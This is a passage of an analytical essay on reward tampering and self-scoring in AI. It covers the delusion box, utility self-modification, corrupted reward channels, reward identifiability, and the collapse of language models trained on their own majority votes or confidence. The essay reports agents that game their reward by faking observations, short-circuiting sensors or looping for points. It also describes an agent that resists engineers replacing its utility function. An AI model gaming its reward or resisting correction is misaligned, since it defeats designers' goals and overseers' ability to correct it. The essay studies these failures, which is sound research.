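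Sutton and Barto add that one machine can contain several agents, each with its own boundary. An engineer could draw a boundary around the part that writes summaries and treat the part that scores them as its environment. The writing part would then have a real task, provided that it couldn't control the scoring part. Drawing the boundary doesn't ensure this, because if the same network does both jobs, training that changes how it does one can also change how it does the other.

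### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a device that lets an agent change what it perceives. They split the environment into an inner environment, which produces an observation *o*, and a "delusion box", through which it reaches the agent. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the inner environment and a program *d* for the box, so it observes *d*(*o*). The initial program leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four agents modelled on AIXI, the idealised reward maximiser. The agents differ mainly in what they count as success.

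The reinforcement-learning agent receives its reward as part of its observation, so it programs the box to show it a reward of 1 at every step. It needn't be certain that the box exists. Let *P* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects from not using the box if the box exists. The expected value of using the box is more than *P*, and that of leaving it alone is less than *Pr* + (1 − *P*). The agent will therefore use the box if *P* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), and may use it at lower values. If *r* is 0.5, this threshold is two-thirds.

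The goal-seeking agent succeeds when its observations meet some condition, and it prefers to succeed soon. If the condition is that its camera shows a tidy room, the box can produce that picture faster than the agent can tidy up. The prediction-seeking agent gets credit for predicting its next observation, so it has the box show it something monotonous. Only the knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses about its environment as it can, avoids relying on the box. It already knows what it has programmed the box to show, so it would learn nothing about the world from watching it.

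Ring and Orseau conclude that the other three agents have no inherent interest in their environment and care only about some inner value. That seems right about those three, but the knowledge-seeker's score is also internal, since the agent computes it from its own history and prior probabilities. This agent is protected because it can't raise the score by choosing what to see. The information has to come from the inner environment. A self-assessed criterion can therefore constrain an agent if the agent can't satisfy it at will. Ring and Orseau's argument for this is less formal than a theorem, and for the knowledge-seeker it covers only an ideal version that already knows its environment.

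The reinforcement-learning agent's utility function is the reward it receives. Using the box raises that reward, so the agent succeeds by its own standard even though its designers don't get what they wanted.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program. In a simplified case, the only possible replacement is a "simpleton" program that always receives a reward of 0. A reinforcement-learning agent that makes the best use of its box then gets a reward of 1 for exactly as long as its original program survives. A survival agent, whose utility is 1 exactly when its original program is intact, would choose the same actions, so nobody could tell from behavior in that environment whether an agent values reward or its own code.

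### Judging the future by the present standard

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that whether a capable agent would replace a demanding criterion with an easy one, if it could, depends on which standard the agent uses to evaluate the replacement. In one of the paper's models, each action includes a choice of the agent's utility function for the next step. A utility function assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each history of actions and observations.

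"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" (Everitt et al., 2016) defines three kinds of agent. A "hedonistic" agent evaluates the future by the utility function it will have then. An "ignorant" agent uses its present utility function but overlooks how a new one would change its behaviour. A "realistic" agent uses its present utility function and takes that change into account.

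Suppose the summariser's current utility function measures coverage, and its summaries score 0.8 on average. It could switch to a function that returns 1 for everything. It would then stop reading the reports, and its average coverage would fall to 0.2. The three agents would estimate the average utility of their future summaries as follows.

| Agent | If it keeps coverage | If it adopts the constant 1 | What it does |
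|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 | 1 | Adopts the constant |
| Ignorant | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 | 0.2 | Keeps coverage |

Everitt and colleagues prove that the pattern is general. The hedonistic agent gets the largest possible value, 1/(1 − γ), by adopting the constant function. The ignorant agent is indifferent to modifying itself, so it may damage itself by accident. If the realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal under the original function, at least in the history that actually occurs. Hibbard had already argued in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that an agent would not modify its utility function, but his agent changes itself only when it expects a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

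Everitt and colleagues call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well. Turner's trash-collecting robot had the same kind of reason to leave its reward button alone. Their result still usefully corrects the idea that intelligence alone leads an agent to lower its standards.

The proof, however, starts with an agent that already has a utility function, *u*₁, and measures performance by *u*₁ on the assumption that it captures what the designers want. Very little in the proof depends on what *u*₁ is. If *u*₁ rewarded mentioning the headings, a realistic agent would refuse an easier function, and it would also resist engineers who tried to replace *u*₁ with a function that rewarded coverage. Evaluating changes by present utility can therefore preserve a goal, but it doesn't explain how the agent got that goal. Kripke's sceptic would ask why the agent's function is *u*₁ rather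 than a rival, as he asks why someone means addition rather than quaddition, but the proof stipulates the function.

The theorem also doesn't prevent an agent from using the delusion box. In the paper's chess example, *u*₁ is the reward in the latest observation. A realistic agent would not replace that function with a constant, but, according to a footnote to the example, it might still alter the chess program to give high reward when it wasn't winning. Hibbard proposed defining utility over the agent's model of its environment instead of over its observations. An agent that wanted the room in its model to be tidy would gain nothing from a picture of a tidy room that it knew was fake.

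This proposal requires the agent to have an accurate model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of a person who models a pistol on the table as a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair. His model is mistaken only because part of it is about the object on the table. The utility function gets its content from the model, so we would still need to explain what gives the model its content.

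A learning agent may also have more than one function that could serve as *u*₁. *Reward Function Design* discusses agents that learn to predict reward and choose plans by their predictions, which can differ from the reward they would get. Many people refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted, even though taking it would be rewarding. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant. He judges the future by his present values, as a realistic agent does, but that leads him to change his reward. If the summariser had learned to value complete summaries, it might similarly tamper with its register to avoid coming to value headings.

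### A reward channel that can be wrong

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the reward an agent observes from the reward it should get. One of its examples is a program in a boat-racing game that circled a lagoon hitting the same targets, and got a high score while losing every race. Another is an imaginary house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

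They add one ingredient to a Markov decision process. Each state *s* has a true reward *R*(*s*), and a corruption function *C* converts this into the observed reward:

observed reward in *s* = *C*ₛ(*R*(*s*)).

In an uncorrupted state, *C*ₛ leaves the reward as it is, but in the shower it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The paper measures a policy by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than the best policy for the same world would. When the agent doesn't know which of many possible worlds it is in, the paper uses the policy's highest regret in any of them.

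Their "no free lunch" theorem assumes that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. Then, for any policy, any starting state and any length of time, the policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy could have. If we write Reg for worst-case regret,

Reg(π) ≥ ½ max Reg(π′),

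where the maximum is over all policies π′.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image, in which a state's true reward is 1 − *R*(*s*) instead of *R*(*s*). The corruption function changes too, so that every observed reward stays the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects a true total of *G* over *t* steps in one world, it collects *t* − *G* in the other. Let *M* and *m* be the best and worst possible totals in the first world, so the best possible total in its mirror image is *t* − *m*. The policy's regrets in the two worlds are *M* − *G* and *G* − *m*. These add up to *M* − *m*, so at least one must be half that or more, and choosing the world with the largest gap between *M* and *m* gives the theorem. For example, if possible totals range from 0 to 10, a policy that collects 7 in one world has a regret of 3 there and 7 in the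 mirror image.

The house robot can't solve the problem by switching from showering to baking cakes, because it can't rule out that the reward for cakes is corrupt and the reward for showering is correct.

A robot that took de Font-Reaulx's view that reward is evidence wouldn't value the signal for its own sake, but it could still do badly if the signal were corrupt. Everitt and colleagues compared two agents that assign probabilities to possible worlds and update them as they learn. One maximises the reward it expects to observe. The other maximises the true reward it expects, and uses observed reward only as evidence. They proved that both can do almost as badly as possible, even under favourable conditions in which few states are corrupt, high true reward is common, and the agent can reach any state and stay there. With 100 states that might be corrupt, of which only two are, the average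 regret can approach 0.99 per step.

The second agent fails because it has to settle on whichever state looks best, and it can't determine from its observations whether that state is corrupt. Treating reward as evidence is sensible, but it isn't enough when the agent has nothing to check that evidence against.

### Learning about one state from another

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so it never receives a conflicting report if the reward is inflated. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe "decoupled" learning, in which an agent in state *s* may receive a report, possibly blank, about the reward of a different state *s*′. They assume that every report from a safe state is correct or blank, and that at most *q* of the other states are corrupt.

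These reports can provably be enough for the agent to learn the true reward function. The proof covers a countable class of possible worlds in which the agent can get from any state to any other. Some policy learns the true reward function in a finite expected number of steps if, for every state *s*′, the agent can observe the reward of *s*′ from at least one safe state or from more than 2*q* states. In the second case a majority vote works, because at most *q* of the reports can be false.

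A three-state example shows the difference this makes. Suppose the summariser can read a whole report, skim the headings, or copy out the first paragraph. Reading has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. The agent knows that at most one state is corrupt, but not which one, if any. Skimming is the corrupt state, because an agent that looks only at headings doesn't notice which findings it has left out, so it observes a reward of 1.

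In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a reward of 1 when it reads, 1 when it skims and 0 when it copies. The true rewards, in that order, are (1, 0, 0), and the observed reward for skimming is corrupt. But three other reward functions fit the observations equally well: (1, 1, 0) with no corruption, (0, 1, 0) with reading corrupt, and (1, 1, 1) with copying corrupt. Further visits won't show the agent which function is true, because each state gives the same observed reward every time. If the agent assumes that nothing is corrupt, it will have no reason to read rather than skim.

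Now suppose the agent can learn the reward of every state from every other state. For instance, after reading a whole report, it might see what was missing from a summary it wrote after only skimming the report.

| State the agent is in | Reported reward for reading | For skimming | For copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Skimming (corrupt) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copying | 1 | 0 | 0 |

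If the true function were (1, 1, 0), the reports about skimming from both reading and copying would be false, so two states would be corrupt. The agent knows that at most one is. Any other function except (1, 0, 0) would also make both of those states corrupt, so the agent can conclude that (1, 0, 0) is the true one. With *q* = 1, the theorem requires more than two observers for each state. Here there are three, so the vote would have worked whichever state was corrupt. Two observers are enough only if they agree, as they do in the paper's own example. If they disagreed, the agent couldn't tell which to believe.

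The agent may be able to make the comparison itself, without an editor, which is encouraging for self-scoring in one respect. But the states must not share their errors. If the network had no way of recognising a finding without a heading, it would give skimming a 1 from all three states, and the vote for (1, 1, 0) would be unanimous. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that, without further assumptions, an agent can't distinguish a world with no corruption from one in which every state is corrupt in a consistent way. The limit *q* rules out the second possibility, but the agent has to be given *q* because it can't learn it from the reports.

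The theorem can also be used to compare training methods. Ordinary reinforcement learning meets the condition only if there is no corruption, since each state has a single observer. An agent that infers values by watching a supervisor learns mostly about states close to the current one, so it may have too few observers for the rest. Stories can describe almost any state from almost anywhere, and people can evaluate situations carefully while the agent is back in a laboratory known to be safe. The paper considers these last two sources the safest, and a combination of several sources safer still. When the theorem's conditions hold, the average regret of the agent that treats reward as evidence falls to zero over time.

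An agent can also do well without ever learning which states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that picks at random among states with high observed reward, instead of choosing the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common enough, its average regret is at most about 0.06. So an agent's high true reward doesn't show that it has learned what the true reward is.

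### What behaviour leaves open

An outsider who tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour faces a similar problem. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) represent an agent by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which converts *R* into a policy π and includes all the agent's biases and limitations. Their hypothetical observer knows π, and therefore exactly what the agent would do in every state, and wants to find the right pair (*p*, *R*) among those for which *p*(*R*) = π.

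Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is. The agent might have this planner and a reward of 0 for everything. It might be a perfect short-term planner whose reward is 1 for whatever it does and 0 for anything else. Or it might have the opposite reward and always choose the worst action available. For example, a summariser that mentions every heading could be trying to leave the headings out and failing every time.

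Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair of reward and planner doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Any such program has to contain enough information to produce the policy, and the strange pairs need hardly anything more. Reversing both the reward and the planner, for example, adds very little to the program. A sensible account of a person's aims and biases takes a longer program than these strange pairs do. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the results depend on the programming language and they have to assume a "reasonable" one.

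Simplicity may help us predict what a trained network will do on a new report, but if Armstrong and Mindermann are right, we can't use it to determine how much of that behaviour to attribute to the network's goal and how much to its incompetence. They conclude that the observer needs "normative assumptions" about the planner or the reward, which can't come from observation.

An interpretationist could accept this, because Davidson's approach already relies on such an assumption. Someone who thinks goals require internal representations could point out that the observer sees only the policy. If engineers opened the summariser and found a component that checks its drafts against a list of headings, they would have a reason to prefer one pair to another. The result counts most strongly against the view that an agent's dispositions to act are enough to determine its goal, without facts about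 its inner workings or principles of interpretation.

Some ambiguity about the reward function remains even if the observer knows how the agent plans. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) treat a data source as a function from each reward function to the data it would produce. They group together reward functions that produce the same data. No amount of data from that source can distinguish between reward functions in the same group.

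For instance, suppose each state *s* is given a number Φ(*s*), and γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) is added to the reward for every step from *s* to *s*′, where γ is the discount factor. The intermediate terms cancel in the discounted total, so every course of events from the same starting point changes by the same amount, −Φ(start), and the optimal policies stay the same. Let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for a finished outline and 0 both at the start and once the summary is complete. The summariser gets an extra 9 for producing an outline and loses 10 for turning it into a summary. The loss comes a step later, so it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the old function, even though the new one appears to favour outlines and discourage summaries.

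Other differences between reward functions can affect an agent's choices when its environment changes. Suppose an editor publishes half the summaries she receives. One reward function gives 1 for every submission, and another gives 2 for publication and 0 for rejection. Both average 1 per submission, so they lead to the same choices. If she starts to publish nine in ten, the first still averages 1 but the second averages 1.8, and an agent with the second might submit work that it would otherwise have kept back. Rewards for events that can't occur in the training environment are not constrained at all. Two functions can therefore lead to the same choices throughout training and different ones later, as with the red doors.

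Skalse and colleagues point out that ambiguity is harmless if every function in the group gives the same result for the purpose at hand. For example, an engineer who only wants a good policy for a fixed environment doesn't need to know which function is true. In their framework, an agent that writes 1 after every summary would produce the same data under every reward function, so all the functions belong to one group and the agent's scores provide no information about which is true.

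More recent work applies this kind of analysis to evaluators who make mistakes. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulation in which a robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, and people watching a video approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. If we know what they believed, we can treat their approval as approval of grasping.

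In Lang and Forré's model, the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features, and the evaluator applies the same weights to the features she believes are present. Suppose an editor is scoring summaries, and the two features are covering the findings and mentioning the headings. If she believes both are fully present in every summary she sees, and gives each summary a 1, we learn only that the two weights add up to 1. She might care only about findings, only about headings, or about both. If she also gives a 0 to a summary she believes has all the headings and none of the findings, headings must have a weight of 0 and findings a weight of 1.

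Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if the evaluator's beliefs about what she observes vary enough to linearly span all possible combinations of features. To use this result, we need to know which features she uses and what she believes about them. Lang and Forré admit that nobody has an explicit list of people's features, and they propose using large AI models to construct an approximation.

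### Where the true reward comes from

Each of these attempts to recover a reward assumes that a true reward exists. In the three-state example, the agent can use the cross-reports to discover that skimming has a reward of 0, but the reports don't make it 0. If an engineer defined the true reward as whatever most of the states reported, she would only have replaced the public screen with three screens and a vote. The assumption that at most one state is corrupt would then no longer be a substantive claim about the agent's errors, because a state is corrupt only if its reports can differ from the true reward.

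Proofs that a reward is unidentifiable bear more directly on grounding. If two reward functions fit everything a source could ever supply, nothing in that source can make one rather than the other the agent's reward. This follows whether or not there is a true reward. The self-reports in the example fit four functions, so the reports alone can't make any one of those functions the standard the agent applies. Other facts might still do so, such as the agent's internal structure or training history.

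Even if an agent knows the true reward, it may not be trying to get it. In the 2017 model, the true reward represents what the designers intended, such as winning the boat race. The two agents that update their probabilities could hold the same beliefs about it and differ only in what they are defined to maximise, which is observed reward for one and true reward for the other. If the cross-reports convinced both that skimming was worth 0, the agent maximising true reward would read the reports, while the other would be as willing to skim as to read, since it observes a 1 either way. A test like Turner's could show which kind of agent a machine resembles, but the model doesn't explain what would make a real machine one kind or the other.

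## Training models on their own confidence and agreement

Mathematical models include a true reward by assumption, but in a training experiment a hidden list of correct answers can take its place. Mathematics problems suit these experiments because a program can check a final answer against the list.

Language models often learn to reason using an answer key. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program gives a reward of 1 to each solution with the correct final answer and 0 to the others, and training makes the rewarded solutions more likely. Keys are expensive, and they become harder to obtain as models reach problems that few people can solve. Some researchers therefore train models on an intrinsic reward, which a program computes only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compares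 several of these rewards. They depend only on how confident the model is, or on how often it gives the same answer. The model doesn't judge its solutions against a stated criterion, as some other self-trained models do.

### Rewards without an answer key

The simplest intrinsic reward is a majority vote. The model writes *N* solutions to a problem, and each solution *y* receives

*r*(*y*) = 1, if *y* has the most common final answer among the *N*;

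*r*(*y*) = 0, otherwise.

If five of eight solutions give the answer 12, two give 15 and one gives 9, each of the five gets a reward of 1, even if the correct answer is 15.

Self-certainty uses the model's probabilities. A model writes a solution one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

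*r*(*y*) = (1/*T*) Σₜ *D*(*U* ‖ πₜ).

Here *T* is the number of tokens in the solution, πₜ is the model's distribution at step *t*, and *U* is the distribution that gives every token the same probability. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. With a vocabulary of only two tokens, a step at which the model gave each a probability of 0.5 would add 0 to the sum, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would add 0.51, and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 would add 1.61. These amounts would be the same whichever token belonged in a correct solution.

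He and colleagues also test three other measures of confidence. The first is the probability of the whole solution, the product of its tokens' probabilities. The second is the average logarithm of those probabilities. The third is low average entropy, where entropy measures how widely the model spreads probability over possible next tokens.

To earn a high score under any of these rewards, the model has to agree with itself or be confident, and it can fail at either. It can't simply give itself a 1, as the summariser could when its own policy produced the score.

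### When a vote is informative

Agreement can be a good sign of correctness. Suppose a problem has two possible answers and the model gives the right one with probability 0.6. The majority of three independent answers is then right with probability

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648.

If the model gives the right answer with probability 0.4, the same calculation comes to 0.352. So with two possible answers, voting raises accuracy above that of a single attempt on questions the model usually gets right, and lowers it on questions the model usually gets wrong.

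With more than two possible answers, voting improves accuracy as long as the model gives the right answer more often than any other. If it gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1, a vote among three samples picks the right answer with probability 0.472, with ties broken at random.

Taking a majority vote over a model's answers won't necessarily improve accuracy, even if the model's average accuracy is 0.6. The model might always get six problems in ten right and always get the other four wrong, in which case more votes would leave its accuracy at 0.6.

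### What training on the vote does

He and colleagues work out what would happen if each round of training on the vote reached its ideal result. Training aims for a large expected reward minus β times the divergence between the new policy and the old one, so a larger β makes change more costly. If *p* is the probability of the majority answer before a round, the best policy for that trade-off gives it a probability of

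*p*′ = *pe*^(1/β) / (*pe*^(1/β) + 1 − *p*).

When β is 1, each round multiplies the odds on the majority answer by *e*, or about 2.72. A majority answer that starts with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.64, then 0.83, then 0.93. The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so these figures are the same whether the majority is right or wrong. The penalty for change doesn't keep the model near its starting point, because each round measures divergence from the previous round's policy.

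He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's probability approaches 1, while the different solutions that lead to it keep their original proportions. This sharpening concentrates probability on the answer the model already gave most often. The proof assumes that the most common answer remains the most common and that every training step makes some progress.

Real training takes partial steps. The researchers tested four separate problems, sampling 1,024 answers at every step to make the vote reliable. Each problem's most common answer began with between 7% and 15% of the probability, had more than 98% after 50 steps, and never lost its lead. Most of the other experiments used only eight answers per problem, few enough that an answer other than the model's most likely one can win the vote by chance.

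The paper extends the argument less formally to most of the other rewards. Self-certainty is a partial exception because it depends on how concentrated the probabilities are at each step, not on whether the model picks the most likely token. An improbable solution can therefore score as well as a probable one, though a model still scores higher when its probabilities are more concentrated.

### Early gains and later collapse

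Most of the experiments use Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. He et al. trained it further on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems.

At first, training on the majority vote did as well as training on the answer key, or slightly better. In a later stage, which researchers call collapse, the reward kept rising while accuracy on the competition problems fell.

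He and colleagues also measured reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match those the answer key would give. Suppose the correct answer is 15, but five of eight solutions end in 12, two in 9 and one in 7. The majority vote wrongly rewards the five 12s and correctly gives no reward to the other three, so reward accuracy is 3/8. If further training makes all eight solutions end in 12, the average reward rises from 5/8 to 1 and reward accuracy falls to 0.

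The researchers varied the training settings to see whether better engineering would prevent the collapse. With the smallest possible updates, most of which used rewards from an out-of-date policy, training on the vote collapsed within 20 steps. Sampling 32 answers per problem made each vote more reliable, but it also strengthened the push towards the winning answer, and the model collapsed within 180 steps. With eight answers or fewer, the model stayed stable for a full pass through the problems. Even with the most stable combination of settings, it collapsed at about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes.

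The five rewards failed in different ways. Training on the probability of the whole solution produced very short solutions, because each added token lowers that probability. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a product of 0.35, and twenty have a product of 0.12. Average log-probability and low average entropy don't penalise length, but they reward predictable text, and the model learned to pad its solutions with repetition. Training on majority voting or self-certainty led to a slower decline, with no collapse within one pass.

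He et al. conclude that all intrinsic rewards eventually collapse, some sooner than others. Their evidence is strong for majority voting but weaker for self-certainty, because training on self-certainty stayed stable however many answers they sampled per problem, although it also brought little improvement.

A deliberately extreme test took one vote on each of 1,024 problems and then made 1,024 updates without voting again. The reward reached 1.0, while accuracy on all three competitions fell to zero. The updates used answers from an outdated policy, which may explain some of the damage, but the reward alone would not have revealed the drop in accuracy.

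The paper also proposes using collapse to predict how much a model will gain from training with an answer key. The longer a model lasts before its reward accuracy falls below 1%, the more it tends to gain. Seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps under settings chosen to speed up collapse. He and colleagues recommend this as a test that takes little compute and needs no answer key. However, their formula for reward accuracy compares each reward with the one a key would give, so it is hard to see how anyone could run the test without one. Someone who saw only the votes would see the reward rising both before and after the collapse.

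### Amplified mistakes and better scores

Because collapse across thousands of problems could hide what happens to each one, He and colleagues picked 25 problems at random and trained a fresh copy of the model on each, using average log-probability as the reward. They checked the model's most likely answer throughout 100 rounds. In 22 cases the answer stayed right or stayed wrong, and the model just became more confident in it. Two answers went from wrong to right, and one went from right to wrong.

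Whether an answer changed seemed to depend on the solution with the highest reward in each round. In the two problems that improved, the model's most likely answer was wrong at first, but its most confident solution was usually right, and training moved the model towards that solution. So training on confidence can correct an error when the model is already most confident in the right answer.

The researchers then trained the model on six problems where the highest-reward solution was mostly wrong, again one at a time. Training strengthened the errors, yet the model went from wrong to right on two test problems it hadn't trained on. This is less surprising given that the same two problems had improved in the previous experiment, so the researchers already knew that the model's confidence on them tended to favour the right answer.

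A larger experiment gives better evidence of the same effect. He and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each problem in DAPO-17k and chose 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. They trained the model on its votes for these problems. At a few early steps, the most common answer was right by chance on one or two problems. After 100 steps, it was wrong on all of them, and the model had nearly settled on its wrong answers. Its scores on two of the competitions still improved.

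The model can't have learned from the votes which answers to those 32 problems were correct, so the improvement must have another source. He and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes the first gains from intrinsic rewards to learning the right output format. Sharpening might also help on problems where the model already leans towards the right answer. In either case, a rise in accuracy during training is weak evidence that the reward was tracking accuracy.

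The number of training problems also mattered. The researchers trained the model on random subsets of DAPO-17k for 600 steps each. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems from three random starting points and got the same pattern, but they tested nothing between 128 and 512. A run on just the 40 problems from one competition also avoided collapse and improved scores on that competition and another.

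Every run had the same number of steps, and each step used 32 problems. The model therefore saw each problem 600 times with the smallest subset, and fewer than 40 times with the subset of 512. The repetition did less harm than one might expect. He et al. suggest that a model can memorise answers to a few problems through small, local changes, whereas a large set changes its behaviour more generally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had diverged about twice as far from the original as the one trained on 32.

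### Why many problems can end up with one answer

Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues reported in 2025 that a language model trained on its own votes can end up giving the same answer to problems that started with different favourites. Sharpening explains why the model becomes certain of its favourite answer to each problem, but not why those answers become the same. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) offers an explanation.

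Ding starts with one problem that has two possible answers, + and −. The model gives + with probability *p*, and training takes a vote of three. The expected push on the log-odds of +, which are ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], is

*F* = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1).

The last factor directs the push towards whichever answer is more probable. The first two shrink the push as the model becomes certain. At *p* = 0.6 the push is 0.048 towards +, at 0.4 it is 0.048 towards −, and at 0.5 it is zero.

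Problems don't train separately in a real network, because they share its parameters. Ding represents this by giving each problem a parameter of its own, *u*ᵢ, and adding one shared parameter, *v*:

log-odds of + on problem *i* = *u*ᵢ + λ*v*.

The shared parameter stands for anything that shifts all the answers the same way, such as a bias toward short answers or toward a particular number. The coupling λ measures how strongly the parameter affects each problem.

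Suppose the model's probability of + is 0.60 on one problem and 0.40 on another. Their pushes on the shared parameter *v* cancel, so it doesn't move. If chance then raises the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.45, the first problem pushes *v* towards + with a strength of 0.068, while the second pushes back with only 0.025. *v* therefore moves further towards +, which increases the imbalance. The effect reverses when the model is confident on both problems. If a similar nudge raises 0.90 to 0.92 and 0.10 to 0.12, the pushes are 0.062 towards + and 0.080 towards −, so *v* moves back. The effect changes direction at probabilities of about 0.21 and 0.79, and between these values, where the model is still undecided, training amplifies any bias common to the problems.

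Whether the bias wins depends on how long the problems remain undecided. With *N* problems, each problem's own parameter receives only 1/*N* of the training signal, while the shared parameter collects the signal from all of them. Adding problems slows the sharpening of each one and gives the bias more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely when the number of problems exceeds roughly

*N*꜀ = Λ꜀ / (λ² ln[*F**/*F*]).

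*F* is the strength of the initial push, *F** ≈ 0.096 is its maximum, and Λ꜀ is the amplification needed to tip the balance. Ding measured Λ꜀ at about 2.6 in simulations.

If the favoured answer to each problem starts with a probability of 0.6, half of these answers are + and half are −, and the coupling λ is 0.2, then ln[*F**/*F*] is about 0.695. The critical number of problems, *N*꜀, is then 2.6/(0.04 × 0.695), or about 93. With 20 such problems, each would probably keep its original answer. With 1,000, nearly all would end up with the same answer. Halving the coupling to 0.1 would raise the critical number to about 370. If the starting probability were 0.8, the model predicts that no number of problems would cause collapse.

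In Ding's simulations, 80% of the initial favourites were correct. In runs that collapsed, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the reward rose to 0.999. The chance of collapse rose from 0 to 1 as the size *N* grew three- or fourfold.

Ding then tested the idea on small Transformers. Each network took six digits as input and predicted whether the first three added up to more than the last three. After brief training on correct answers, the networks were 82% to 92% accurate, and they then trained on votes alone. In one condition, none of the six runs collapsed with 16 training problems, but all six did with 512 or more.

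A second design removed the shared bias by running the network on the six digits, running it again with the two halves swapped, and subtracting the second result from the first. Anything that pushed both results the same way cancelled out. None of the 168 runs with this design collapsed. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared bias causes collapse in these networks.

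The formula was much less successful at predicting which networks would collapse. Simulations of the theory, based on each network before self-training, predicted the usual outcome in 71% of cases, while predicting collapse every time would have been right in 73%. One confident network should have been almost immune, but 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. Ding suggests that this is partly because couplings change as a network learns. He didn't test a pretrained language model, and nobody knows what value of λ would describe Qwen3-1.7B-Base, so the figure of 93 can't explain why He and colleagues saw collapse somewhere between 128 and 512 problems. The theory does explain why there should be such a threshold.

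### Attempts to prevent collapse

Rewarding a model for keeping its answers balanced across problems is an obvious remedy if one shared bias causes the trouble. Ding tried this on a Transformer that would otherwise have collapsed. With a large enough bonus, the network stopped giving the same answer to everything and ended up with about as many confident +s as −s, but its accuracy was still no better than chance. Other shared directions had taken over, and the network now sorted its inputs by a rule unrelated to which half had the larger sum. No simple feature of the digits matched that rule more than 58% of the time.

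Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Co-rewarding*, change where the votes come from. In their first method, the model answers each problem and also a reworded version of it. The majority answer to each version decides the rewards for the other, so an answer earns nothing if it is popular only under one wording. In the second method, a teacher supplies the votes. The teacher is a slowly moving average of the model's own past versions:

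new teacher = α × old teacher + (1 − α) × current model.

If α were 0.99, the teacher would move 1% of the way towards the current model at each step. A third method combines the two. The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen3-8B-Base solved after training on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. This model is related to the one in He and colleagues' experiments, but larger.

| Training | GSM8K (school problems) | MATH500 | AMC (competition) | AIME 2024 (harder competition) |
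|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 72.4 | 20.9 | 3.8 |
| Answer key | 87.3 | 82.6 | 54.2 | 17.2 |
| Majority vote | 89.8 | 79.8 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| Reworded problems | 93.7 | 81.2 | 51.2 | 15.1 |
| Slow teacher | 92.4 | 80.8 | 53.5 | 14.5 |
| Both | 91.0 | 81.4 | 54.1 | 13.3 |

All three methods beat ordinary voting on the first three tests and did worse on the hardest one. Zhang and colleagues report that training was also more stable. On the school problems, every method that used votes beat training on the answer key, which is odd if votes are an imperfect substitute for it. The untrained model scored 28% on easy problems and 72% on harder ones, which suggests that much of the gain on the easy ones came from learning how to present an answer.

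Both changes make the vote partly independent of the answers it scores. When the current model drifts, it can fail to match its teacher, much as the summariser in June could fail to match the copy its engineers stored in March. But the independence is limited, because the model may misunderstand a problem in the same way under both wordings, and because the teacher, unlike the stored copy, gradually follows the model. If the model settled on a wrong answer and kept giving it, the teacher would eventually vote for it too.

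Another approach is to reward variety directly. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) analyse exploration, their name for any training term that keeps probability spread over several answers. They find that the model always settles on one answer when exploration is weaker than a lower threshold, and always stays spread out when it is stronger than an upper one. Between the two thresholds, the outcome depends on where the model starts.

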